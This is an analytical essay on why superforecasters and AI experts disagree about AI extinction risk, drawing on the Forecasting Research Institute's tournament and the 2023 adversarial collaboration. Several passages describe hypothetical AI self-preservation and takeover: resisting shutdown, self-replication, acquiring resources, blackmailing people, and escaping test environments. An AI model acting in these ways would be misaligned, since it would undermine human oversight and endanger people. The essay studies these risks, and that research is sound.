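In both groups, people with higher intersubjective accuracy gave lower estimates of risk. Hadshar reports that the top fifth of superforecasters on this measure gave a median of 0.088% for extinction caused by AI by 2100. The top fifth of AI experts gave a median of 0.24%, which is below the figure for superforecasters as a whole. The top experts' median was less than three times the top superforecasters', compared with eight times overall. The pattern was stronger for extinction from any cause. According to Clancy, the experts who were best at predicting others' forecasts gave 1.1% and the worst gave 32%.

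Clancy interprets this to mean that people who best understand their opponents end up less worried. If so, the experts' high figures partly reflect a poor grasp of the case against them. But only five AI experts were in that top fifth. Superforecasters also know each other well, and they were better than experts at predicting other superforecasters but about equal at predicting experts.

People also tend to assume that others think as they do. An expert who gives 30% and expects everyone else to say 15% will score badly in this group, but would have scored better in a more worried one. That would penalise the most worried people without showing that they were wrong. This can't fully explain the result, because it would favour people near the middle of their own groups, and the best predictors were well below the middle. Being good at predicting other people's forecasts also doesn't necessarily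 make someone good at predicting events. When the Forecasting Research Institute later scored the short-run questions, it found no correlation between accuracy and beliefs about existential risk.

### Percentages and odds

The institute also surveyed the public, whose answers depended heavily on the format of the question. The median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5% when people answered in percentages and 1 in 15 million when they answered in odds, a 750,000-fold difference.

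However, the versions also gave respondents different examples of other probabilities as a guide, so either the odds format or the examples could have lowered the answers. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement suggested separating the two effects by giving some people percentages with very unlikely examples, such as dying from lightning, and giving others odds with common examples, such as the roll of a die.

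The tournament didn't test whether experts would have shown the same effect. An employee of the institute, replying in a personal capacity, thought the effect would be smaller, because most experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to thinking about probability. Another reader answered that a much smaller effect could still be huge, and wondered whether a different format might have turned the experts' few percent into 1 in 50,000. That seems unlikely, because the median AI expert gave 0.02% for 2030 in the percentage format, so the format did not prevent small answers. It may still have shifted the figures for 2100 slightly.

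The organisers' background documents may also have influenced the estimates. A commenter on Hadshar's post pointed out that four of the seven earlier estimates of AI risk listed in these documents were exactly 5%. Experts might have stayed close to that number while superforecasters, who have more practice at resisting such cues, moved away from it. The list could also have held estimates down. A participant who put AI extinction at 22% suspected that others saw the 10% in the documents as the extreme view and did not want to look even crazier. The public's answers in percentages tell us very little about how likely they think extinction is, and the format is also a reason to treat the experts' 3% as approximate.

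### What the teams wrote

Each team had to summarise its members' arguments, and Hadshar quotes many of these summaries. The summaries show which reasons people gave, but not how many of those people were experts.

Some of the arguments for a high estimate start from what is possible, which Furedi would call possibilism. One team asked "what is to prevent an AGI from building self-replicating nanobots" that could cause a mass extinction. This leaves doubters to prove safety without giving any indication of how likely the nanobots are. The same team imagined a military computer virus that learns to improve itself and launches an attack on 1 May, under cover of the holiday parades. The detail makes the story easier to picture but less probable, because an attack on 1 May is less likely than an attack at some point in the year.

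Other arguments on the same side were about likelihood, and events could prove any of them wrong. One team noted that people in an earlier forecasting contest had underestimated AI progress on most of the tests but overestimated it on the one related to safety, and took this as a sign that safety research was falling behind. Others wrote that companies would hand control to AI systems because it was efficient, or that an AI system might resist being switched off so that it could keep pursuing its goal.

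The sceptics mostly argued that it would be hard to kill everyone. About two million people live in the Sahara, and perhaps ten thousand belong to tribes with no contact with the outside world. An AI system would have little reason to hunt them down, and the outcome would not count as extinction if as few as 5,000 people survived. This is a good objection to a high forecast for extinction but a much weaker one to the 12% forecast for catastrophe, which would leave most of humanity alive. Some sceptics also relied on what they could or couldn't imagine. One wrote that "a human will always be kept in the loop" but gave no evidence for it.

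So the tournament included both worst-case reasoning and ordinary arguments about probability. We can't tell from the summaries which of them produced the experts' 3%.

### Who signed up and who stayed

The experts were volunteers, many with ties to effective altruism, and 51% of them dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement suggested that spending months on a forecasting tournament is normal for a superforecaster but odd for a busy academic, so the academics who agree and then stay may be unusually open to strange ideas, including the idea that AI will end humanity. The reader proposed giving everyone a personality test and recruiting academics from unrelated fields for comparison.

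Nobody has shown that the experts who left were less worried than those who stayed, and there were ordinary reasons to leave. One participant recalled spending about 90 minutes on a first forecast about pandemics, then waiting more than a week for comments, by which time they had forgotten the details. If people left because they were bored or busy, their leaving may not have changed the median much.

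Karger defends the figures on the grounds that they roughly match those from earlier academic surveys of experts about extinction. But those surveys may share the same fault, and samples biased in the same direction would tend to give similar results. A commenter on Hadshar's post pointed out that only 17% of the people invited to a 2022 survey of AI experts had replied, and thought worried experts were more likely to reply.

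The organisers may also have let in people who belonged in neither group. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten who was neither an academic nor a superforecaster believed the tournament had accepted them. Another participant remembered someone forecasting that fewer than 100 people would ever live in the future. Such answers affect the medians less than the quality of the discussion.

The nuclear forecasts are a useful check on how much effective altruism contributed. People in the movement usually think nuclear war is much less likely than AI to end humanity. Toby Ord, whose book *The Precipice* is well known in the movement, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war at 0.1% over the century to 2120. The tournament's nuclear experts gave 0.55% for extinction alone, a narrower outcome over a shorter time. If the experts had taken their numbers from the movement, their nuclear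 forecast should have been lower. The nuclear experts may have had fewer ties to the movement than the AI experts did, so selection could still account for much of the AI figure, but it could not explain the nuclear one by itself.

### Why so few people changed their minds

Even the most active participants rarely changed their views, despite the money offered for persuading others. The institute went back to a few forecasters in May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and most kept their estimates.

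Alexander thinks the discussion of AI was too thin to settle much. Many participants had probably never come across the arguments about AI extinction before, and he doubts that a couple of months of discussion, alongside many other questions, was enough for even clever people to absorb them. He relies largely on the account by McCluskey, the worried superforecaster. The organisers asked people to focus on at least 15 of the 59 questions and encouraged them to look at more. Someone who spent 40 hours on 15 questions would have had less than three hours for each, including the reading. McCluskey would rather have spent the time on a few central disagreements, such as how suddenly AI might go from human to superhuman ability.

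McCluskey also found that many superforecasters saw recent progress in AI as another round of hype, and he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. His main success was with someone who couldn't see how a machine could understand cause and effect. He pointed this person to the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed a mathematics of causes, and they came to think that the problem might be solvable. In this case he managed to pass on missing information, but it took individual attention, and he suspected that the person had other doubts that the two of them never discussed.

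The format didn't help. Several participants complained about slow comment threads and hastily written notes, and one said they felt no connection with anyone on a team of a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. Another wanted calls where people could examine their assumptions. But one participant thought most of the best discussions came in the later stages.

If Alexander is right, the stalemate is weaker evidence against the missing-information explanation than it first appears. In the earlier example with invented numbers, the failure to persuade cut the chance of that explanation from 20% to 8%, because we supposed that if missing information were the cause, sharing it would fail only 30% of the time. If the discussion was so poor that it would have failed 80% of the time even then, the chance falls only to 18%.

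Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that critics can always say this about such projects, and that he wanted to know how much engagement would be enough. By his estimate, the 22 participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's follow-up study spent 50 to 100 hours on the subject with very little convergence, and he saw no evidence that 1,000 hours would have made them agree. His reply is strong for those 22 people, but the institute had picked them because they disagreed so sharply. The superforecasters who had barely looked at the subject in 2022 may have been easier to persuade.

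## The adversarial collaboration: eight weeks of argument between opposed groups

The 2023 follow-up ran from 1 April to 31 May. Readers of the tournament's results had complained that the two sides barely engaged with each other, and that nobody who could argue well for AI risk had taken part. The organisers designed the new study partly to test those complaints. They recruited 11 people for each side and had them work on a single disagreement for eight weeks.

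Rosenberg and colleagues chose sceptics who had given estimates below 1% and had stood out in the tournament for well-reasoned forecasts and a cooperative manner. For the concerned group, they started with names from staff at Open Philanthropy, which was paying for the study, and then looked more widely among AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. They wanted people who could argue the concerned case clearly. That is sensible if the aim is a good argument, but people chosen for this reason may be less willing to change their minds.

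Several concerned participants also had strong public records of accurate short-run forecasting. One commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary claimed that several of them matched or beat the sceptics on geopolitical questions, but expected the sceptics to do slightly better as a group. Some people with good forecasting records therefore gave high estimates of the risk, so the collaboration did not simply set good forecasters against people who knew about AI.

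The sceptics did most of the studying. The organisers gave them a reading list on AI risk, including a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy. Most of them also attended three one-hour sessions where they could question experts from DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, and each had to summarise the other's view. Between calls, participants argued on an online forum, where moderators stepped in a few times when the discussion turned combative. The organisers paid participants by the hour for up to ten hours a week. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

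Because of this imbalance, the study better tests whether the sceptics lacked information than whether the concerned group did. The sceptics had a good chance to learn what the concerned group knew, but the concerned group spent less than half as long learning what the sceptics might know about how predictions of upheaval usually turn out.

### How far the forecasts moved

At the start, the median concerned participant put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 25%, and the median sceptic put it at 0.10%. Eight weeks later, the figures were 20% and 0.12%. The ratio between the two groups' median odds fell from 333 to 208.

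In a group of 11, the median is the sixth-highest forecast, so one or two people can shift it by several points. The concerned group still moved in a consistent direction, as six people lowered their forecasts and nobody raised theirs. The sceptics showed no clear direction. Five raised their forecasts, four lowered them, and another only corrected a typing error. Their average fell from 0.54% to 0.46%, while their median rose.

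Most of the movement therefore came from the concerned side, and much of it had little to do with the sceptics' arguments. GPT-4 had come out shortly before the study began, and politicians and the public were starting to react. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts cited that reaction or the regulation they now expected. One went from 60% to 30%, partly because a slowdown in AI research now seemed more feasible. Another went from 25% to 20% because influential people were taking the risk more seriously than expected. The third went from 21% to 18% after considering regulation, which they had left out of their original reasoning. Of the other three, one had learned more about how often animal species died out after humans arrived, one had moved some probability from catastrophe to a "takeover" by AI that people survive, and one gave no explanation.

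These reasons are hard to reconcile with a strong form of worst-case reasoning. The release of GPT-4 gave people who already feared AI a vivid new reason for alarm, so if vividness had been driving their estimates, we would expect some to have risen that spring. Instead, three concerned participants treated the public response as evidence about how likely a catastrophe was, and lowered their estimates. But three people is a small sample, and someone whose estimate is inflated by dread can still adjust it when the news is good.

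### Whether they understood each other

In a final survey, the organisers asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side, which let them compare each group's own case with its opponents' summary of it. The sceptics wrote that many things would have to go wrong in a short time, that killing everyone is hard, and that theory should not count for much without real examples. The concerned group listed all three when summarising the sceptics' case. The sceptics correctly reported that their opponents were worried about rapid progress, competition that makes developers careless, and alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. Blake, a sceptic, wrote his summary of the concerned group's case from their point of view and complained of the sceptics' "smug dismissiveness".

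The concerned group also understood the charge of possibilism. One member, whom Rosenberg and colleagues call Pascal, listed among the sceptics' best points that a story about how a catastrophe could happen is a poor basis for a probability. Pascal still put the risk at about 9%, so he presumably thought his estimate had a better basis than that.

Sceptics were much more likely than concerned participants to list the need for great caution about extreme dangers, even unlikely ones, as a good argument for concern. A sceptic called Claire wrote that since nobody knows what advanced AI could do, we should "prepare/scenario plan for the absolute worst". This worst-case reasoning is close to Clarke's possibilism. Most people who offered the argument thought the risk was tiny. Concerned participants, who are accused of relying on it, seldom offered it as one of their best. This is some evidence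 that their high estimates rested on other grounds, although people do not always know what moves them.

The mutual understanding makes it less likely that missing information explains the gap. By the end, the sceptics had read the main arguments, questioned specialists and shown that they could state the opposing case. They might still have lacked knowledge that is harder to convey, such as the feel for the technology that comes from building it. The groups also didn't understand each other perfectly. Seven of the 11 sceptics and six of the 11 concerned participants said they were satisfied with the other group, but three concerned participants were dissatisfied, and some people said that their opponents had misunderstood them.

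Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary disagreed about how much it mattered that the sceptics hadn't changed their minds. One said that failing to convince people chosen for their scepticism is very different from failing to convince superforecasters picked at random. A domain expert who had been in the sceptical group agreed, but thought the result was still informative, because the sceptics might have found flaws in their early thinking and raised their forecasts by a few points. Another commenter argued from the two studies together that ordinary superforecasters would probably have kept their views even after good discussion. In the tournament, a fairly ordinary group had kept theirs after imperfect discussion, and in the collaboration, a more sceptical group had done so after much better discussion.

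That is a reasonable guess, but neither study tested it. The thorough discussion involved superforecasters who already held firm views, and those most open to persuasion had a less thorough one. A much better test would give randomly chosen superforecasters 80 hours and the same reading list.

### What they agreed about

The two groups had nearly the same expectations about how capable AI will become this century. The organisers defined "powerful AI" as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance of it by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. So the sceptics' doubts about extinction did not come from expecting AI to stall.

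At a participant's suggestion, the organisers also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes that AI might cause over the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in average life satisfaction to below 4 out of 10. The median probability of at least one of these happening was 40% in the concerned group and 30% among the sceptics. 80,000 Hours put this result near the top of its account of the research. But the agreement depends on combining all the outcomes over the full thousand years, and the groups expected them at very different times.

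| When one of the bad outcomes happens | Concerned median | Sceptical median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not within the thousand years | 60% | 70% |

(Each figure is a separate median, so the columns do not add up to exactly 100%.)

The concerned group saw this century as the dangerous one and thought later risk would be slight if humanity came through it. The sceptics put the yearly risk at roughly 0.1% until 2200 and about a fifth of that afterwards. They still gave a 1 in 13 chance of one of these outcomes within the lifetime of many children alive today, so they were much less complacent than their 0.12% for existential catastrophe makes them look.

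The timing of the predicted risk fits different starting assumptions better than it fits dread. A disaster in 2300 would be about as terrible as one in 2060, but the concerned group gave far lower figures for the later centuries than the sceptics did. A general habit of inflating awful outcomes would not lead to such low figures for the years after 2100, though nearby dangers may frighten people more than distant ones.

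### The outcomes they disagreed about most

The same survey asked about particular outcomes by 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues report these medians, and the last column is the concerned group's median divided by the sceptics'.

| Outcome by 2100 | Concerned | Sceptics | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction intentionally | 12% | 0.02% | 600 |
| AI causes human extinction unintentionally | 3% | 0.01% | 300 |
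| People use AI to cause human extinction | 0.5% | 0.03% | 17 |
| Misuse of AI makes most lives much worse | 2% | 4% | 0.5 |
| Powerful AI exists but is not widely deployed | 4% | 20.4% | 0.2 |

Extinction is equally final whether AI or people cause it, so if its gravity were pushing up the concerned group's figures, it should have pushed up all three extinction forecasts by similar amounts. But the ratio between the two groups' forecasts is 600 when AI acts on its own intentions and only 17 when people misuse it. Small probabilities don't explain this difference either, because the sceptics' figures for all three are about equally small. The difference comes from the concerned group, which distinguished sharply between causes.

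The fourth row supports the same conclusion. The concerned group gave a lower probability than the sceptics to widespread misery through misuse of AI, even though that prospect is frightening. These are quick answers from 11 people in each group, and some people may find a hostile machine more frightening than a murderous human. But the pattern looks much more like a dispute about what AI systems will do than like a general tendency to expect the worst.

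Forecasts of economic growth support this reading. The organisers asked whether world output would grow by more than 15% in any single year by 2070, far faster than in any year on record. The median forecast was 43% in the concerned group and 2% among the sceptics, and even the lowest forecast in the concerned group was higher than the highest among the sceptics. Six of the 11 concerned participants thought growth on that scale would make a catastrophe less likely. So the groups disagreed about how likely upheaval was in general, not just harmful upheaval.

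### From powerful AI to AI in charge

The organisers also asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future and hold at least as much power over us as we had over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. Three of the 11 sceptics answered "never". Some participants did not think such a change would necessarily be bad, so the answers are not simply estimates of danger.

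Since the sceptics expected powerful AI by 2100, they had to explain the wait of three and a half centuries. Several argued that the last 5% of tasks could take AI much longer to master than the first 95%, just as self-driving cars handled ordinary roads fairly early but took much longer to handle rare and awkward situations. Others mentioned Moravec's paradox, the observation that some physical skills any toddler has, such as grasping objects, are harder for machines than chess. An AI system without such skills would struggle to control resources in the physical world. Sceptics also expected training data to run short, and thought companies and governments would adopt the technology slowly or decide against it.

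The concerned group replied that an AI system would not need a body, because it could pay, trick or blackmail people into acting for it and do much of the rest through computer networks. They also thought that AI would speed up AI research once it could do the work of human researchers, so the last 5% of tasks might not take long.

The sceptics extrapolated from the slow spread of earlier inventions, and the concerned group from the recent pace of AI. We would see answers like 2450 if superforecasters habitually expected change too late, but also if the sceptics were right about how slowly institutions adopt new machines.

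### Goals, survivors and safeguards

Rosenberg and colleagues think a large part of the dispute is about how often a capable AI system would acquire goals that lead it to kill people. The concerned group relied heavily on instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate goals. An AI system told to cure a disease and one told to make money would both do better with more computers, and both would fail if somebody switched them off. Either might therefore come to treat people as obstacles without hating them. Concerned participants added that a system trained on a safe goal might pursue a different one outside its training environment.

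The sceptics accepted that this could happen. They objected that the argument shows dangerous goals are possible but not that they are likely, the same complaint Furedi makes about possibilism. A sceptic called Gus put the chance that a superintelligent AI would seek human extinction at 15%, and suspected that some other sceptics would find even that high. Blake compared humanity to cockroaches, which people kill in their kitchens but have never tried to wipe out worldwide. Others argued that violence and deception are risky and take a lot of resources, so an intelligent system would often have easier ways to get what it wants, and that systems trained on human writing would probably absorb human values.

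The objection is fair against anyone who argues only that "it could happen". But instrumental convergence is a claim about likelihood, because it holds that most goals give a system reasons to gather resources and resist being switched off. The claim may well be false, or true only of systems unlike those that companies will build, but experiments on AI systems can count for or against it.

Disagreement about how hard it would be to kill everyone explains a smaller part of the gap. When the organisers asked how likely AI was to kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period, the concerned median was 32% and the sceptical median 1%. Dividing each group's final forecast of existential catastrophe (20% and 0.12%) by these medians gives a rough estimate of how often it expected such a disaster to become existential. The result is about 6 times in 10 for the concerned group and 1 time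 in 8 for the sceptics. The concerned figure is therefore 32 times the sceptical one for the disaster itself, but only about 5 times for its becoming existential. Dividing medians is crude, and an existential catastrophe could take more than five years, but the groups clearly disagree mainly about whether billions of people will die, and much less about whether some would survive on remote islands.

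The groups also expected different things of governments and companies. Sceptics thought dangers would become obvious while there was still time to deal with them, and gave a 20.4% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 without being widely deployed. The concerned group gave a 4% chance, because it expected commercial and military rivalry to push developers forward. Some of its members proved most willing to change their minds on this point, since news about politicians and regulation had lowered their forecasts.

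### Long arguments and the choice of past cases

The groups also differed in their wider outlooks. The sceptics assumed by default that the world changes slowly, while the concerned group assumed that more intelligent species have tended to displace others. The concerned group also trusted multi-step theoretical arguments more. Gus objected to risk assessments built on "thought experiments not evidence", and Blake, like Furedi, brought up the millennium bug.

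If the concerned group accepted a long chain of speculation only because it ended in catastrophe, that would be worst-case reasoning in belief. But both groups used chains of several steps, and much of their disagreement can come from which outcome they treated as the default. A sceptic might think extinction by 2100 needs four things to happen: superintelligent AI arrives in time (30%), it wants people gone (Gus's 15%), nobody stops it (20%), and it manages to kill everyone (10%). Multiplying these gives 0.09%. A concerned participant might think survival needs four things to go right, and give each a generous 93%. The chance that all four go right is about 75%, which leaves a 25% chance of catastrophe. Apart from the 15%, these inputs are invented, but the results come close to the two groups' starting medians without anyone treating a mere possibility as likely.

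The sceptic's estimate may be too low because it multiplies the probabilities of steps that are not independent. An AI system capable enough to be dangerous would also be harder to stop. The concerned participant's 25% is too high if a single failure would not be fatal. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the concerned group began its own case with the need for many things to go right, but the sceptics left this out when they described that case. So although the sceptics could repeat most of their opponents' arguments, they may have missed the assumption that made those arguments seem strong.

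Another commenter was more critical of the concerned group. They accepted that whoever predicts a break with history bears the burden of proof, and that this probably explains why the group's arguments are long. But they wrote that this doesn't make the arguments more reliable, because long arguments about the future usually turn out to be wrong. They added that people who work on AI safety have a motive to believe the arguments, because if the arguments are right, those people may be among the most important in history. Such a bias would come from self-importance rather than dread.

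This critic nonetheless found a much shorter argument more persuasive, which is that if we create agents more powerful than ourselves, they may end up dominant. The critic called it a kind of base-rate argument from the history of colonialism and empire, but thought the comparison weak because we get to design the new agents. The concerned group's point about large mammals and the sceptics' point about slow change also rest on past cases, and the hard question is which cases resemble AI most.

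One concerned participant lowered their forecast after learning more about how often other species died out once humans arrived, which suggests that at least some of the group took those cases seriously as evidence. The frequency would hardly matter to someone who cited the mammals only to show that displacement can happen. Relying on this comparison looks more like using a different reference class than like possibilism, though dread may still have made the comparison attractive.

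The organisers left it to future work to study whether the concerned group would also trust long arguments on other subjects, and whether personality plays a role. They noticed that sceptics spent more time on each question and were better at meeting deadlines. Some early readers guessed that the concerned group would score higher on openness to new experience.

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026), a separate study, analysed what guests on the Lex Fridman Podcast said about AI between 2018 and 2026. It used several language models to break each argument into its premises, then compared optimists with pessimists. On existential risk, 40% of the basic disagreements were about what causes what, 26% about forecasts, 19% about present facts and 11% about values. For example, the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both treated extinction as unacceptable in their interviews,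 but they disagreed about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up and whether we could recover from a failure.

Across all the AI topics, pessimistic conclusions rested on an average of 5.85 premises and optimistic ones on 5.47. Koçak and colleagues suggest that pessimists may have felt they had to argue at greater length, which fits the point about the burden of proof. A difference of less than half a premise is little evidence that one side builds elaborate theories while the other sticks to plain facts.

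These results count against the idea that pessimists about AI simply care more about extinction than optimists do. But if fear makes someone too ready to believe that AI will escape control, the method will record a disagreement about causes without detecting the fear. Some of the arguments look possibilist. Yampolskiy concluded that nobody can guarantee permanent safety, which by itself doesn't tell us how likely a failure is in the next decade or century. The podcast's guests were also not the study's participants, and may have argued differently for an audience.

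### Low estimates and strong precautions

Many sceptics did not think their low estimates were a reason to relax. One described the risk as "low at a glance but far too high considering the stakes". Blake, who estimated the risk at about 0.2%, put the other side's label, "concerned", in scare quotes because he considered himself concerned too.

The sceptic who went furthest wanted the same policy response to a 1% and a 25% chance of losing 60% of humanity. Those numbers are close to the two groups' medians for that outcome, 1% and 32%. With 8 billion people alive, a 1% chance of losing 60% of them means 48 million expected deaths, and a 25% chance means 1.2 billion. Someone who went by expected deaths alone would usually give up far more to prevent the second. The responses should be the same only if 1% already justifies everything worth doing, or if the size of the probability stops mattering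 once it passes some threshold. The sceptic explained that both figures "easily cross the threshold".

This is worst-case reasoning about what to do, and it came from the group that gave low probabilities. If a person can give the stakes that much weight and still put the risk at 1% or less, caring intensely about the worst case does not by itself produce a high estimate.

Ordinary cost-benefit reasoning can lead to a similar conclusion. A superforecaster from the tournament, who criticised the concerned group's arguments in the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, wrote that even a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction would probably justify spending a small share of world output on prevention. At the time, spending on AI safety was far below that. But people who agree that a risk is too high can still disagree about how much to sacrifice to reduce it. They might all be willing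 to pay for more safety research, for example, but disagree about whether to stop building more capable systems.

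## What the cruxes reveal

If dread keeps someone's estimate high, that person should find it hard to name evidence that would lower it. The collaboration offers a way to check this, because participants spent much of the eight weeks looking for cruxes, questions whose answers would change somebody's estimate of the risk. Concerned participants named several events that would cut their estimates by more than half. But they thought most of those events were unlikely, and no single question due for an answer by 2030 was likely to close much of the gap.

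### How participants proposed and rated cruxes

Rosenberg's team and the participants came up with about 250 possible cruxes, many of them on the forum or in video calls between opponents. Every two weeks the team chose about 11 promising ideas and turned them into yes-or-no questions, nearly all with a deadline of 2030. Participants spent about ten minutes forecasting each one, and about an hour on each of four questions that the team thought deserved more care.

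For each question, participants estimated the chance of a yes and the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 if the answer was yes. The organisers then calculated the estimate for a no, using the rule that the estimates for yes and no, weighted by how likely each answer is, must average to the person's current estimate. The rule holds because anyone who expects their estimate to rise on average should raise it now. For example, someone who puts the risk at 10%, thinks yes and no are equally likely, and would move to 15% on a yes must move to 5% on a no.

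One sceptic ran into this rule during the project. They had put the risk at one in 100 million, then told someone on a call that there was perhaps a 50% chance that events in the next seven years would change that forecast, almost certainly upwards. They realised the forecast was probably too low already, so they multiplied it by ten. They later multiplied it by ten again, "with frankly very little in the way of logic".

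Other forecasts broke the rule outright. Someone whose overall forecast is 1% cannot consistently give a crux a 50% chance of resolving yes and say that a yes would raise their forecast to 5%, because the yes case alone contributes 2.5%. The organisers threw out 13 forecasts as incoherent, about 2% of the total.

### Value of information

The value of information (VOI) of a question is how much one person expects the answer to change their estimate. It is high if an answer is reasonably likely and would move the person a long way:

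VOI = c × K(y, r) + (1 − c) × K(n, r)

Here r is the person's current estimate of the risk, c is the chance of a yes, and y and n are the estimates after a yes and after a no. K measures how far a new estimate p is from an old estimate q, using logarithms to base 10:

K(p, q) = p × log(p/q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The organisers chose a logarithmic measure because many sceptics gave tiny probabilities, and they thought a move from 0.1% to 0.2% was often more significant than one from 15% to 18%. The formula only partly reflects that view, since the second move still scores almost nine times as high as the first.

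The percent of maximum allows a better comparison between the groups. It divides a question's VOI by the VOI of a crystal ball that reveals whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe. The crystal ball's VOI is 0.244 for someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at 25%, but only 0.0034 for someone who puts it at 0.1% and already feels nearly sure of the answer.

Rosenberg and colleagues found that participants' own best questions had a median value of 5.29% of the maximum in the concerned group and 9.53% among the sceptics. They made up two examples to show what values of roughly that size look like.

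| | Concerned example | Sceptical example |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate now | 25% | 1% |
| Chance of a yes | 20% | 20% |
| Estimate after a yes | 6.2% | 3.37% |
| Estimate after a no | 29.7% | 0.41% |

In both examples, the weighted average equals the starting forecast. For the concerned person, 20% of 6.2 plus 80% of 29.7 is 25.0. For the sceptic, 20% of 3.37 plus 80% of 0.41 is 1.0. No participant gave these answers, and the example sceptic's starting forecast is ten times the median sceptic's.

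The examples show that a question can matter a good deal even when its value is "5% of the maximum". A yes would cut the concerned person's estimate by three quarters. The value is low because there is an 80% chance that the answer will be no, which would raise the estimate by less than five points.

### The strongest shared crux

A question can teach two people a lot without bringing them closer together. To measure whether it would, the organisers used the value of discrimination (VOD), which compares the disagreement between two people now with the disagreement they can expect once they know the answer. The disagreement between estimates a and b works out as:

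disagreement = (a − b) × log(odds of a ÷ odds of b)

VOD = disagreement now − (w × disagreement after a yes + (1 − w) × disagreement after a no)

The weight w is the pair's combined probability of a yes, which the organisers calculated from the geometric mean of the two people's odds. A positive VOD means the pair should end up closer together, making the question a convergent crux, and a negative VOD means they should end up further apart. The percent of maximum is the share of their current disagreement that should disappear.

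The best convergent crux was about METR (then called ARC Evals), which tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities. Participants forecast whether METR or a similar group would find by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The 11 people on each side formed 121 pairs of opponents. For 49 of those pairs, this question was expected to reduce disagreement more than any other, counting both its ten-minute and one-hour versions. The runner-up ranked first for only seven pairs.

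Blake, a sceptic, and Yael, a concerned participant, were the median pair on this question.

| | Blake | Yael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a yes | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk estimate now | 0.2% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| After a yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| After a no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

A yes would widen the gap between the two, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly at all, while a no would narrow it, again because Yael would move. Their combined chance of a yes is only about 22%, so their disagreement is expected to shrink, by 5.35% on a logarithmic measure. Rosenberg and colleagues apply that percentage to the original gap of 22.7 points and get 21.48, whereas averaging the gaps in the table gives about 21.7. By either method, the best shared crux is expected to reduce the gap by only about one point.

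Even that point depends on Blake and Yael disagreeing about how likely a yes is. If both gave it the same chance, each person's estimates after a yes and after a no would average to their current estimate, and the gap in percentage points would average to its current size. The gap should shrink only because Yael's probability of a yes is higher than the combined forecast, so she would learn more from a no.

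The median sceptic was more responsive than Blake. A yes would raise this person's estimate tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, but they gave a yes only a 1% chance. The concerned group's median chance of a yes was 25%, and it will be possible to see in 2030 which group was closer. If the concerned group is right, the sceptics will learn far more from the question than they expect, because recalculating the sceptics' VOI with the concerned group's chances raises the median about 120-fold.

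The median concerned participant's forecast would fall from 25% to 22.78% if the answer were no and stay at 25% if it were yes. Members of the group disagreed, though, about how a yes would affect the risk. Some thought it would mean less time to prepare. Zoe would be a bit less worried, because it would show that evaluators were good enough to catch the behaviour. Riley couldn't tell how these effects would balance out. Among the sceptics, James pointed out that a model might have the three abilities "only barely", and that people would probably respond by strengthening their safeguards.

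### What would count as a yes

The strict resolution rules require METR or "a project with similar objectives" to conclude by 31 December 2030 that state-of-the-art models can make detailed, workable plans for duplicating themselves without direct human help, obtain the resources they need, and resist attempts to shut them down outside a controlled environment. The models must show all three abilities in the real world or in tests that closely simulate it. The evaluators set the standard for what counts as effective, and if they disagree, a panel of experts decides.

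Not every alarming report from 2025 or 2026 therefore settles the question. An AI agent that escapes a test environment and breaks into another company's computers has shown that it can evade some controls and perhaps acquire resources, but not necessarily that it can copy itself or survive a determined effort to switch it off. A developer's own account of such an incident is also different from a conclusion by an evaluator like METR. Evaluations can fall short too, for instance if a model manages each step separately in simplified tests but nobody shows that it could do the same in realistic conditions.

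The wording is also less precise than it looks. Renting servers from several companies, so that some copies of a model survive when others go offline, might count as resisting shutdown. Or the model might have to break into well-defended computing centres and keep running there, which is far harder. Two careful evaluators could therefore reach different conclusions about the same model. Incidents and tests may make a yes more or less likely, but the question should count as open until the institute declares a result, as should the other cruxes with a 2030 deadline.

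### Different evidence for each group

Apart from the METR question, the two groups mostly wanted to know different things. The table gives the median answers to some of the more informative questions. At the start of the project, the groups' median estimates of the risk were 25% and 0.1%.

| By 2030 | Concerned: chance of a yes | Concerned: risk after a yes | Sceptics: chance of a yes | Sceptics: risk after a yes |
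|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.10% |
| Experts accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 2% | 5% | 0.10% |
| Two major powers are at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% | 2% | 0.20% |
| METR or a similar group finds the three abilities | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk at 5% or more | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1% |
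| Top superforecasters expect technology that could cause extinction by 2100 | 40% | 25% | 20% | 0.75% |
| AI swings an election on its own initiative | 2% | 20% | 0.3% | 1% |
| Developers try to disable a costly AI system after it seeks power | 30% | 30% | 5% | 0.20% |

The concerned group cared most about alignment and the people who study it. A theoretical solution to alignment would lower the group's median estimate from 25% to 2%, but would not change the median sceptic's estimate, because the sceptics didn't share the worry it would address.

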